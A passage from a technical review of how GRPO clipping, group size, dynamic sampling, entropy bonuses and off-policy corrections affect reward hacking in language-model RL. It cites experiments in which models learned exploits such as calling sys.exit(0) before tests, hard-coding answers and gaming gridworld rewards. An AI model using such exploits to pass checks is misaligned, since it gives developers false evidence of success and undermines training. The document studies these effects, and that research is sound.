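Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the algorithm favors common behavior when the reward does not, which matters more for reward hacking than whether random rewards improve mathematics. Their setting was much simpler, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm without clipping, did not. An honest solution and an exploit that both pass a checker also earn equal rewards. But GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation, and this comparison does not separate the effect of this division from that of clipping.

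Oertell and colleagues also trained a Qwen mathematics model using GRPO with random rewards. Performance rose with one seed and fell with another, so a single run could easily be misleading about what the algorithm favors.

### Exploits that start out common or rare

These results suggest that the effect of clipping on hacking depends on how common the exploit is initially. If the policy already uses an exploit often, a tight upper bound may help keep the exploit more common than legitimate solutions. The exploit's tokens are already likely and seldom reach the bound, while a rare legitimate solution can gain only a little probability each time it succeeds. As entropy falls, the policy also becomes less likely to find the legitimate solution again. Raising ε_high would give that solution a better chance of becoming as common as the exploit.

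If the exploit is rare and the policy mostly solves the task honestly, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. A loose clipping bound lets the exploit become common faster than a tight one does, because each success can raise its probability more.

One environment can contain both cases. On easy prompts, honest solutions may be common and test tampering rare, while on harder prompts most passing programs may be wrong. In the environment where Deng and colleagues saw hard-coding overtake accidental passes, a higher ε_high might have made correct programs more likely to displace the accidental passes, but it might also have made hard-coding spread sooner.

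Clip-higher is more likely to change when hacking starts than the final hack rate. The bound does not alter which response earns more reward, and in the idealized example, raising it from 0.2 to 0.28 shortens the exploit's climb in probability by only about a quarter. The final rate could still change if clip-higher prevents a collapse that would have ended exploration before the policy found the exploit, or if it keeps honest solutions common enough to compete with the exploit.

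### Larger groups

Larger groups give the policy more chances to write an exploit on each prompt, and they increase the advantage a response gets when it is the only success in its group. That advantage is √(G − 1) for a group of G responses, so it rises from 3.87 in a group of 16 to 7.94 in a group of 64.

Larger groups can push the policy harder toward a rare exploit, even though GRPO averages over the rollouts in a group and so gives each one less weight. If the policy uses an exploit with a small probability p and nothing else succeeds, a group of G rollouts contains pG exploits on average. Each contributes √(G − 1)/G to the update, so the expected push toward the exploit is about p√(G − 1). Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group roughly doubles this push, even if training uses fewer prompts to keep the total number of rollouts the same.

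The doubling comes from dividing by the standard deviation. In variants that only subtract the mean, the expected push is p(1 − 1/G), and the same change in group size raises it by 5 percent. A developer who wants larger groups for exploration could use such a variant to avoid much of the extra reinforcement of rare exploits, but this would also reduce the extra reinforcement of rare honest solutions.

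Larger groups are also more likely to include an honest success. If the policy solves a prompt 2 percent of the time, a group of 8 has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one honest solution, and a group of 64 has a 73 percent chance. An exploit that is the only success in a group of 64 has an advantage of 7.94. If the group also contains one honest success, each has an advantage of 5.57. The overall effect therefore depends on whether the policy can solve the prompt at all. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts could make hacking start earlier, but one simple exploit worked on every problem in their environment, which probably favored the exploit.

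### Dynamic sampling

Dynamic sampling in *DAPO* discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples new prompts until the batch is full. It was the last technique added and accompanied the largest single gain, from 42 to 50 points. Training with it also reached the same performance in fewer steps.

In mathematics with checked answers, a group with one success usually contains one correct solution. If the reward can be gamed, that success may be a cheat, and dynamic sampling does not separate the two because it filters only by whether a response passed. A prompt that the policy never solves therefore stays out of training until one rollout cheats successfully, which gives the group mixed rewards and makes dynamic sampling keep the prompt.

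Plain GRPO would also reinforce that exploit, because a mixed group produces an update with or without the filter. But the filter increases the number of mixed groups in each update. If 30 percent of groups have mixed rewards, a batch of 512 prompts contains only about 154 that contribute to an unfiltered update. To fill the whole batch with mixed groups, the program has to sample about 1,700 prompts. Each step then contains about 3.3 times as many chances to discover and reinforce an exploit, so hacking may start at an earlier step even if it takes just as many rollouts.

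Filtering also shifts training toward harder prompts, because a prompt that the policy solves every time drops out and a harder one takes its place. Models seem to hack more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five already trained models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with planted exploits. In most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. The experiment did not involve training, so it does not show whether filtering increases hacking.

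The filter also drops a prompt once every rollout on it uses the exploit. It replaces that prompt with others on which some rollouts don't use the exploit, and training can spread the exploit to those prompts. Without filtering, the fully hacked prompts would stay in the batch and slow all further learning.

A secondary reward, such as the one for correct formatting in the coding environment of Golechha and colleagues, can make dynamic sampling filter out fewer prompts. A group in which every program fails can still have mixed rewards, which keeps the prompt in training before any response cheats. The first exploit then makes less difference to whether the filter keeps the prompt.

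### Raising ε_high and group size to produce hacking

The closest thing to direct evidence on clipping comes from the UK AI Security Institute's runs with models that knew about the exploits only from synthetic documents. Golechha and colleagues found that they had to encourage exploration to get these models to hack, so they raised ε_high and the group size together. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

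The Olmo result fits the prediction for rare exploits. After training on the documents, models mentioned the planted exploits in 25 to 30 percent of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent for models without that training. But the trained models very rarely used an exploit when the prompt for a coding problem gave no hint. A looser upper bound and larger groups should help an exploit most when its starting probability is small but not zero.

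The researchers changed two settings at once and do not report matching runs with the original values, so this was not an ablation. Either change could have caused the hacking, or the models might have learned to hack without them after more training. The researchers had also switched to harder problems, which they say made hacking more consistent. Neither GPT-OSS model hacked, so the two changes were not enough on their own, at least within the length of those runs.

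No published experiment appears to vary ε_high alone on a task with a gameable reward and measure the hack rate. A useful one would also vary how common the exploit is before RL, for instance through the number of cheating examples in fine-tuning, because the predicted effect of ε_high is opposite for common and rare exploits. It would also need several updates per batch, because otherwise no token would reach the bound and every value of ε_high would give the same result.

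## Entropy bonuses

Clip-higher lets a rare token's probability grow faster once the token has been rewarded, while an entropy bonus favors a more even spread of probability whether or not the added variety increases reward. In theory, the bonus should make a rare exploit more common relative to honest solutions and a common exploit less common. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested a case in which the exploits were common. A small bonus left them in place, and a larger one made the model's output incoherent.

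### The best policy under a bonus and a penalty

For a single prompt, the objective with both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty is

Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where H(π) is the entropy over whole responses, α is the weight of the bonus and β is the weight of the penalty. Expanding the divergence and collecting terms gives

Σ π(y) [r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] − (α + β) Σ π(y) log π(y)

The policy that maximizes this is

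π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β)) / Z

With α at 0, this is the optimum under a KL penalty alone, which keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions. With a bonus, the odds between two equally rewarded responses become

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)]^(β/(α+β))

The exponent is below 1 whenever α is positive, so the odds move toward even. The exponent depends only on the ratio of α to β, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales both weights equally, leaves it unchanged.

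Suppose a prompt has one honest response and one exploit that earn the same reward, and the reference model writes one of them 20 times as often as the other. The formula gives these hack shares:

| Weight of the bonus | Exponent | Hack share, exploit rare | Hack share, exploit common |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| α = β/4 | 0.8 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| α = β | 0.5 | 18.3% | 81.7% |
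| α = 3β | 0.25 | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| Bonus only (β = 0) | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The bonus never reverses which of the two responses is more common. These figures are derived rather than measured, assuming that training reaches the best policy.

A small bonus would barely change how fast an exploit spreads. On a prompt that the model cannot solve honestly, the average advantages of an exploit and a failure differ by about 2.6 when the hack rate is 1 percent. A bonus with α = 0.01 adds 0.01 × log(99), or 0.046, to that difference, an increase of less than 2 percent. Once the hack rate passes 50 percent, the bonus works against the exploit, but just as weakly.

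The example also allows only one way of writing each response. A real policy can write an honest program or an exploit in many ways, and the bonus favors whichever has more versions. Suppose honest solutions are 20 times as likely as exploits in total, and each kind spreads its probability evenly over its versions. With α equal to β, the new odds of an honest solution against an exploit are the square root of the product of 20 and the ratio of honest versions to exploit versions. The hack share falls from 4.8 to 2.2 percent if there are 100 times as many honest versions, but rises to 69 percent if there are 100 times as many exploit versions.

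An entropy bonus could favor some kinds of test tampering. A program that calls `sys.exit(0)` before the tests run will pass regardless of what else it contains, so the policy can vary the rest of the text and earn the bonus. An honest program leaves less room for variation because all of it has to be correct. The bonus would instead disfavor an exploit that works only with one exact string.

### Robustness to changes in the reward

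A theoretical argument also supports using entropy bonuses to protect against badly specified rewards. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward over a certain set of altered reward functions, and they suggest that this may be useful when a reward is misspecified.

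In one simulation, the researchers trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal and then placed an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the policy trained without one always used the same route and almost always hit it.

Whether this helps against reward hacking depends on which altered rewards the set contains. Eysenbach and Levine describe them as rewards that are not much lower than the original for any state or action. For a choice among a finite number of responses, with α at 1, an altered reward r̃ belongs to the set if

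log Σ exp(r(y) − r̃(y)) ≤ ε

A large cut to the reward of even one response makes the sum large. Eysenbach and Levine also point out an odd feature of the set: the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, removed this oddity by replacing the entropy with the KL divergence from a uniform reference policy. The two choices have the same optimal policy but different guarantees. If Δ(y) is the amount by which the altered reward is lower than the original, and β is the weight on the divergence, their condition for a single choice is

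Σ π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

If the reward is unchanged, every Δ(y) is zero and the sum is exactly 1, so the set now includes the original reward. A larger β also makes the set larger. But any reduction in reward must come with an increase elsewhere. In a gridworld example from Brekelmans and colleagues, the worst-case change at a state next to the goal lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving up or down toward water.

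An exploit requires a different kind of change. The true reward equals the gameable reward except on exploits, where it is lower by 1, and it is not higher anywhere. If the reference policy uses the exploit with probability q, the sum is 1 + q(e^(1/β) − 1), which exceeds 1 for any positive q. The true reward is therefore outside the set, and it makes no difference whether the designer knows about the exploit. (This calculation applies the condition to a pass/fail reward. Neither paper makes it.)

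The guarantee is also weak for long texts, even for the changes it covers. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the average altered reward is at least the average original reward minus the policy's weighted divergence from a uniform policy. Suppose a policy always earns a reward of 1 with responses of 100 tokens, has an average entropy of 1 per token, and chooses from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Its divergence is about 1,090, so with a weight of 0.01 the guaranteed reward is −9.9, which is no use when the reward is either 0 or 1.

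Eysenbach and Levine found that only relatively large entropy coefficients produce robustness, and their analysis uses a coefficient of 1. Language-model training uses far smaller coefficients. *EEPO* (2025), a study of exploration in training on mathematics, calls a coefficient of 0.001 substantial.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a more general theorem, that for any collection of reward functions there is some training reward whose maximum-entropy policy is robust to the whole collection. This does not solve the problem either. The proof constructs that training reward as the logarithm of a policy that is already robust, so the developer has to find such a policy first. The developer also has to specify the collection. To protect against an exploit, the collection would have to include a reward function that gives the exploit no reward, and a developer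 who does not know about the exploit cannot write one.

The theory does suggest a benefit after training. If a developer repairs a loophole, a policy that has kept some honest solutions can still solve the task, much as the robot arm could still take routes around the obstacle. This is a reason to preserve a variety of solutions, but the benefit does not lower the hack rate while the loophole is open.

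### Gridworlds with a hidden reward

Çağatan and Zhao made a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small tasks in which an agent moves around a grid. In some tasks, the reward the agent receives (the observed reward) differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. A language model receives the grid as characters and chooses to move up, down, left or right for up to 50 steps. The prompt identifies the agent's symbol but gives no goal.

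Two of the tasks that they used for training have exploits:

- In Boat Race, the agent earns a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers wanted it to complete laps, but it can also step back and forth over a single arrow.
- In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a punishment for this only when a supervisor is present, whereas the hidden reward always counts it.

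The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Without an entropy bonus, models of every size learned both exploits. These are the approximate rewards for the two larger models:

| Task and model | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
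| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |

The 7B figures for Absent Supervisor after training cover only two of the three runs, because the third stalled. The 14B runs on these two tasks ended before they fully converged. The smaller models also ended with a hidden reward near zero in Absent Supervisor, far below their observed reward.

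Training raised the hidden reward in every row of the table, so the models did not get worse at the intended task, but they still fell well short of achieving it. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps in Boat Race without training on the task and averaged a hidden reward of 48.

Çağatan and Zhao then added an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models converged on the same exploits, and the training curves were indistinguishable from those without a bonus. With a coefficient of 0.1, the output became incoherent and the reward fluctuated at large negative values. Çağatan and Zhao do not give separate figures, model sizes or the number of seeds for these runs, so the result is only a rough indication.

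The failure at a coefficient of 0.1 makes sense because a policy could gain about as much from random text as from solving the task. A uniformly random choice among 150,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.9 nats, so its bonus is about 1.2 per token, while GRPO scales the advantages in a group to a standard deviation of 1. At 0.01, the largest possible bonus is only 0.12.

The failure at 0.01 is more informative because Boat Race is close to the case in the derivation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an average observed reward of 24 by completing laps, and the trained models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth, so the two behaviors earn nearly the same reward. (Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum observed reward at about 50, but they inferred that from the original gridworlds, which had a different episode length.) With α and β both at 0.01, the best policy would have kept the probabilities of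 the two behaviors closer to equal than the best policy under a KL penalty alone.

Training did not get near that policy. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never sampled the lap-completing strategy in their main runs, and an entropy bonus can rebalance two behaviors only if the policy sometimes produces both.

The evaluation could also have missed a small effect, because the hidden reward was measured at a sampling temperature of 0.4, which makes likely tokens even likelier. At that temperature, odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one token over another become about 1,800 to 1. If the bonus had preserved a few laps, the measurement would have missed most of them.

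Poor exploration also caused failures in Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, so there is no gap between them to exploit. The smaller models learned to walk into water, which ended the episode and its step penalties. The 0.01 entropy bonus did not correct this either.

In these gridworlds, the exploit is easy to find and the intended behavior is hard to find, so more exploration should reduce hacking. In many coding environments, the exploit is rare. The experiment is therefore evidence that a small bonus may fail to remove a common exploit, but it doesn't show whether the same bonus would help a policy discover a rare one.

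### Random tokens and different plans

According to Çağatan and Zhao, the bonus fails because it encourages variation in individual tokens, whereas the policy must follow a different course of action over many steps to find the intended behavior.

Suppose a lap in Boat Race takes eight moves, and the policy makes each move in the right direction with a probability of 10 percent. It will complete a lap in one attempt out of 100 million. If an entropy bonus doubles the probability at every move, the chance rises to one in 390,000, which is still too small to matter. If the policy instead decided once per episode whether to go around the track, the same 10 percent probability would lead it to attempt a lap in one episode out of ten.

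A language model's output can have high entropy even when its plan stays the same. In the gridworlds, the model writes out its reasoning before each move, and it can vary the wording while still stepping back onto the same arrow. Changing the prompt affects the plan more directly. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any training.

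A prompt does not change what the reward favors. Absent Supervisor trained models with a prompt that encouraged them to visit unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The models explored more at first, then found the shortcut and converged on it as before.

*EEPO* makes a similar argument about mathematics. It hypothesizes that a policy usually has several ways to approach a problem, one of which dominates. An entropy bonus or a higher sampling temperature flattens the distribution, but the dominant approach is still sampled most often and therefore still receives most of the reinforcement. In one of its runs, entropy fell sharply within the first few steps despite a bonus of 0.001.

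Its sweeps measured accuracy on math problems with checked answers, not reward hacking. With Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 21.0 percent for GRPO alone, 21.5 percent at the best sampling temperature, and 23.9 percent with the best entropy coefficient. Accuracy peaked at a temperature of about 1.2 and fell sharply at 1.5.

Extra randomness should do more to help a model find exploits that need one unusual token than exploits that need a long plan. Sampling temperature illustrates this. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1, an exploit's first token has a probability of 0.001 percent, and each later token has a 0.1 percent chance of being an error that spoils the attempt. The table gives the expected number of successful exploits per million rollouts.

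| What the exploit needs | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unusual token | 10 | 68 | 464 |
| The token, then 300 without an error | 7.4 | 26 | 23 |
| The token, then 1,000 without an error | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.02 |

Real models choose among thousands of tokens and can recover from many errors, so only the direction of these changes is meaningful. A higher temperature makes the shortest exploit much more common but the longest one rarer. A call to `sys.exit(0)` is close to the first row, while searching a repository's history for a future fix and copying it is closer to the last.

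Randomness damages long honest solutions in the same way. With the same error rate, a 300-token solution succeeds 74 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 39 percent at 1.2 and 5 percent at 1.5. If the alternative is the one-token exploit, the number of honest successes per exploit falls from about 74,000 to about 110 as the temperature rises from 1 to 1.5. Adding randomness can therefore raise the hack share even when it makes the policy worse overall.

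A model can hit short targets by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only about 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved every problem at least once, which the paper attributes to the small number of possible answers. A policy that guessed evenly among 30 answers would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success in a group of 32. If exactly one of the 32 guesses were correct, GRPO would give it an advantage of 5.6.

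Once an exploit is common, randomness should make a model use it less often. The *Countdown-Code* model hacked less under random sampling, which is consistent with this, but that result comes from a model that had finished training and does not show what an entropy bonus would do during training.

Some methods are meant to vary a response's plan instead of its tokens. *EEPO* samples half of a group of responses and then, if entropy is low, temporarily updates the sampling model to make those responses less likely before sampling the other half. This raised average accuracy in the same mathematics experiment to 26.1 percent. With a gameable reward, the method would push the second half of the group away from the most common kind of response in the first. This could uncover honest solutions if the policy mostly hacked. If the policy mostly solved the task honestly, the method could uncover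 exploits that ordinary sampling would have missed, including ones that take many coordinated steps.

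## Corrections for off-policy data

An off-policy correction changes how much each rollout counts, because a slightly different model generated it, whereas a KL penalty, clipping range or entropy bonus changes how the policy moves. These corrections affect whether a run collapses, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares training with and without one on a gameable reward. In theory, an accurate correction helps exploits and honest solutions alike, while capping or discarding extreme weights may delay a rare exploit.

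### Old copies and rounding errors

Generating rollouts takes up much of the time in language-model reinforcement learning, so many systems generate them on some processors while others update the model. The rollouts then come from an older copy of the policy, a problem called staleness. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes one arrangement in which the generator receives new parameters in the middle of a response, so several versions of the model may each write part of it. A maximum lag of eight worked best in that arrangement.

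Rollouts can be off-policy even when the generating and training software use identical parameters, because the two round differently. Most systems use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. The rounding errors accumulate over a long response. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses.

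Zheng and colleagues separate the two sources by writing the probability ratio for a token as a product:

π_θ / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_θ / π_old)

Here μ_old is the older copy's probability as computed by the generating software, π_old is the same copy's probability as computed by the training software, and π_θ is the current policy's probability. The factor π_old/μ_old measures numerical mismatch, and π_θ/π_old measures staleness.

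### Weights, caps and masks

The importance weight is the ratio w = π_θ/μ_old. Multiplying a token's contribution to the update by w counts the token about as often as the current policy would have written it. Large weights make training erratic, so developers usually limit them. Truncation replaces w with min(w, C) for some cap C. Masking sets w to zero when it exceeds C and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

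Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 percent under the generator and 0.4 percent under the trainer, so its weight is 4. If the generator reaches the same context 100,000 times, it samples the token about 100 times, whereas the trainer would have sampled it about 400 times.

| Correction | Weight of each occurrence | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| Exact | 4 | 400 |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 200 |
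| Masking above 2 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation halves the token's influence compared with an exact correction but doubles it compared with no correction. Masking removes the token altogether. (If the fourfold difference came from staleness and the rollout earned a positive advantage, GRPO's clipping would block the update too. Clipping against π_old does nothing about numerical mismatch.)

A token-level weight does not account for how likely the rest of the response was. The exact weight for a whole response is the product of its token weights, and this product can become very large. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a weight of 1.005, the response has a weight of about 147. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, avoids this by adjusting the whole-response weight for length before clipping it.

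### Stability on mathematics problems

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy on them close to 100 percent. They capped importance weights at 3 or masked those above 3, and repeated the comparison in two training libraries. They also tried FP16, another 16-bit format with a smaller range than BF16 but eight times its precision.

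| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed early |
| GRPO, token-level truncation | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO, masking whole responses | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

GSPO stayed stable longer than GRPO with token-level truncation and earned higher rewards, even though it did not use the generating software's probabilities. In FP16, all the algorithms performed almost equally well. The importance weights are close to 1 at that precision, so the choice of correction should also matter little for reward hacking.

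When Zheng and colleagues made several updates per batch to their mixture-of-experts model, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay to handle the stale data. Routing Replay makes the training software reuse the earlier choice of sub-networks.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncation and masking sometimes delayed collapse but did not prevent it. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied runs without staleness corrections and found that the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. Among runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before collapse.

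A correction that postpones collapse allows a longer run, which gives the policy more time to find an exploit. It might also increase hacking indirectly by letting a developer keep a high learning rate. In the multiplication environment of Li and colleagues, a higher learning rate turned slight suppression of a shared exploit into almost constant hacking, though that environment is very small and had no stale data.

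### Predictions for a rare exploit

The formulas allow several predictions about a rare exploit, but no one seems to have tested them. Importance weighting, like clipping, applies equally to exploits and honest solutions. A more accurate correction makes training follow the reward more closely, even if the reward can be gamed.

When an exploit is becoming more common, stale rollouts should slow its growth, because they come from an earlier policy that used it less. If the current policy would use the exploit in 0.4 percent of rollouts, a batch of 1,024 would contain about four examples on average, and only 2 percent of batches would contain none. If the policy that generated the batch used it in only 0.1 percent, the average falls to about one example, and 36 percent of batches contain none. An importance weight of 4 corrects for the lower rate on average, but it cannot reinforce an exploit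 that is missing from the batch.

When an exploit appears in a group of responses sampled from an older policy, its advantage can be too large. *COPC* (2026) points out that even with corrected weights, the advantage still depends on the old policy's responses. Suppose the old policy used an exploit in one of eight responses and the current policy would use it in four, with no honest successes in either case. The single old exploit has an advantage of 2.65, and a weight of 4 raises its contribution to 10.6. In a fresh group, the four exploits would have an advantage of 1 each, for a total of 4. An "exact" token weight can therefore reinforce an exploit too strongly as it becomes more common. Capping the weight at 2 would reduce the contribution to 5.3.

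A cap slows the exploit more when the exploit's probability rises quickly. A token that gains 20 percent per update passes a ratio of 2 after four updates, but one that gains 5 percent needs 15, so with a lag of eight updates it would never reach a cap of 2. Masking has a stronger effect because it stops all direct reinforcement of the token once the ratio passes the limit. But the staleness part of the ratio returns to 1 whenever the generator receives the current parameters, so both methods are more likely to delay hacking than to prevent it.

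Numerical mismatch between training and inference changes the probability ratio more for rare tokens than for common ones. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch acts like a shift in a token's log-odds, and that the size of this shift varies much less with the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of 1 raises a rare token from 0.1 to 0.27 percent, a ratio of 2.7, but raises a common one from 90 to 96 percent, a ratio of only 1.07. A fixed cap of 2 would truncate the ratio only for the rare token. The paper proposes a looser cap for unlikely tokens, which should preserve more of the reinforcement for both rare exploits and rare honest solutions.

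The masking rule also affects which tokens are kept for training. According to *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026), IcePop masks tokens by their probability ratio, while KPop uses a KL divergence calculated in both directions. If a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, the ratio is 4, but the divergence is below 0.003 in either direction. If it rises from 50 to 60 percent, the ratio is only 1.2, but the divergence is about 0.02. KPop could therefore keep a token from a rare exploit that IcePop would discard.

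Masking whole responses may favor short exploits over long solutions, because mismatch accumulates with length. For example, suppose the logarithms of the token weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the weights average 1. Masking responses with a weight above 3 would then remove about 3 percent of the total weight of 100-token responses but 67 percent for 1,600-token responses. The size of this bias is uncertain, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and a model may reason at length before writing a short exploit. Discarding stale rollouts could have a similar effect. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that ranking rollouts by raw staleness may reject more of the harder problems, because longer responses become staler while the model writes them.

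Mismatch can also help a policy discover an exploit. *AIS* (2026), which studied rollouts generated at 8-bit precision, found that rounding errors encouraged exploration early in training by exposing the trainer to responses it would otherwise rarely have sampled, but later destabilized training. If those responses include an exploit that the generator produces four times as often as the trainer would, the exploit's weight is 0.25. An exact correction cancels the extra reinforcement on average, but the exploit may still enter training sooner than it would without the mismatch. A cap on large weights does not affect a weight this small.

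### Stale training against imperfect rewards

The closest measurement is in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), for which Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. A 410-million-parameter reward model supplied the training reward, and a separate 6.7-billion-parameter gold model judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. The researchers varied how stale the data was by generating 1 to 64 small batches at a time and then making one update on each, so the last updates used the stalest data.

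With PPO, the gold win rate was highest when every batch was fresh, was about the same with two batches at a time, and fell as staleness increased further. The stale runs followed the same curve of gold win rate against the policy's distance from its starting point, only more slowly, so their lower win rates do not indicate worse reward hacking. This suggests that with an exploitable reward model, staleness delays both useful learning and over-optimization. The experiment covered only one summarization task with small models and did not compare runs with and without an importance-weight correction.

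A lag of one step made almost no difference. In a larger experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with the online DPO algorithm, synchronous training and training with a one-step lag both ended with a win rate of 57.2 percent against human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

The UK AI Security Institute's coding runs also used a small lag of one step, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports hacking in most of them. The researchers logged importance ratios but did not compare these runs with synchronous ones or test them with and without a correction, so we cannot tell from the results whether the lag or its correction changed when hacking began.

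### Replaying old successes

Training repeatedly on the same data can have a different effect from training once on slightly stale data. When Noukhovitch and colleagues made two or three updates on each batch instead of one, the policy moved further from its starting point to reach the same gold win rate.

Replay extends this reuse over many steps. Park and Chang's method stores whole groups of rollouts with mixed rewards in a buffer, together with their original advantages and token probabilities. At each step, it prioritizes groups whose rewarded tokens are still unlikely or whose unrewarded tokens are still likely. It skips any group on which the policy has changed too much and adds the rest to the fresh data, up to a fixed limit. When the buffer is full, it discards the oldest groups. Park and Chang tested the method with fixed, automatically checked rewards and did not measure reward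 hacking.

With a gameable reward, the buffer could preserve an exploit that the policy would otherwise lose. An exploit that was the only success in a group of eight keeps its advantage of 2.65 in the buffer, even if the policy has since learned to solve the prompt legitimately. Training can then reinforce the stored exploit again without the policy generating a new one.

The clipped objective limits this effect. If the exploit's decisive token had a probability of 0.1 percent when the program stored it, and ε_high is 0.2, replay directly raises the token's probability only while it is below 0.12 percent. The push also weakens as that probability falls, to half its original strength at 0.05 percent and a hundredth at 0.001 percent. Replay should therefore be better at keeping a rare exploit near its stored probability than at reviving one that has almost disappeared or spreading one that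 is already growing.

The check for policy changes may not remove such a group, because it averages the squared change in log probability over all the group's tokens. In a group of eight 300-token responses, a hundredfold fall in the probability of one decisive token raises the average only about as much as a 10 percent change in the probability of every token.

Stored rewards create another problem when a developer fixes the checker during a run. An exploit that passed the old checker keeps its positive advantage in the buffer, so replay can still reinforce it after the fix. The developer can prevent this by emptying the buffer or by rescoring the stored responses and recalculating their advantages.

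## Gradient regularization under exact and gameable rewards

Most experiments on stabilizers use only one kind of reward, so it is hard to tell how much their results depend on it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (ICML 2026), Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models on the same arithmetic problems with a rule-based reward and then with a language-model judge that the policy could fool. A KL penalty lowered accuracy with the rule-based reward but raised it with the judge. Gradient regularization, the method they propose, gave the highest accuracy with both, but in another group's test it only delayed hacking.

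### Penalizing the gradient

The gradient records how fast the objective changes as each parameter changes. Its norm (its length as a vector) is large wherever a small change in the parameters would alter the average reward a lot. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared norm from the objective:

J(φ) − (γ/2) ‖∇J(φ)‖²

Here φ is the parameters, J is the average measured reward, and γ sets the regularization strength. There is no reference model, so the policy can move any distance from its starting point.

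Calculating the gradient of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it by nudging the parameters. If g is the gradient of the loss (−J), each training step works like this:

1. Calculate g from a batch of rollouts.
2. Move the parameters to φ + εg, which slightly lowers the reward.
3. Calculate the gradient again at this point, using the same rollouts, and call it g′.
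4. Return to φ and update the parameters with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε in place of g.

Where the objective is nearly linear, g′ is close to g, so the regularization has almost no effect. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the expression in step 4 reduces to g′. The program therefore updated the original parameters using a gradient calculated at slightly worse ones. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older method, does much the same, but it moves the parameters a fixed distance before calculating the gradient.

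The rollouts in step 3 come from the unperturbed policy, which makes them slightly off-policy. Ackermann and colleagues did not correct for this. On a summarization task, with one run per setting, reusing the rollouts gave a best win rate of 58.4 percent, compared with 54.6 percent with importance weights and 53.0 percent with fresh rollouts. With reuse, the method also adds little time to each step. In one setup, generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

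### From flat optima to an accurate reward

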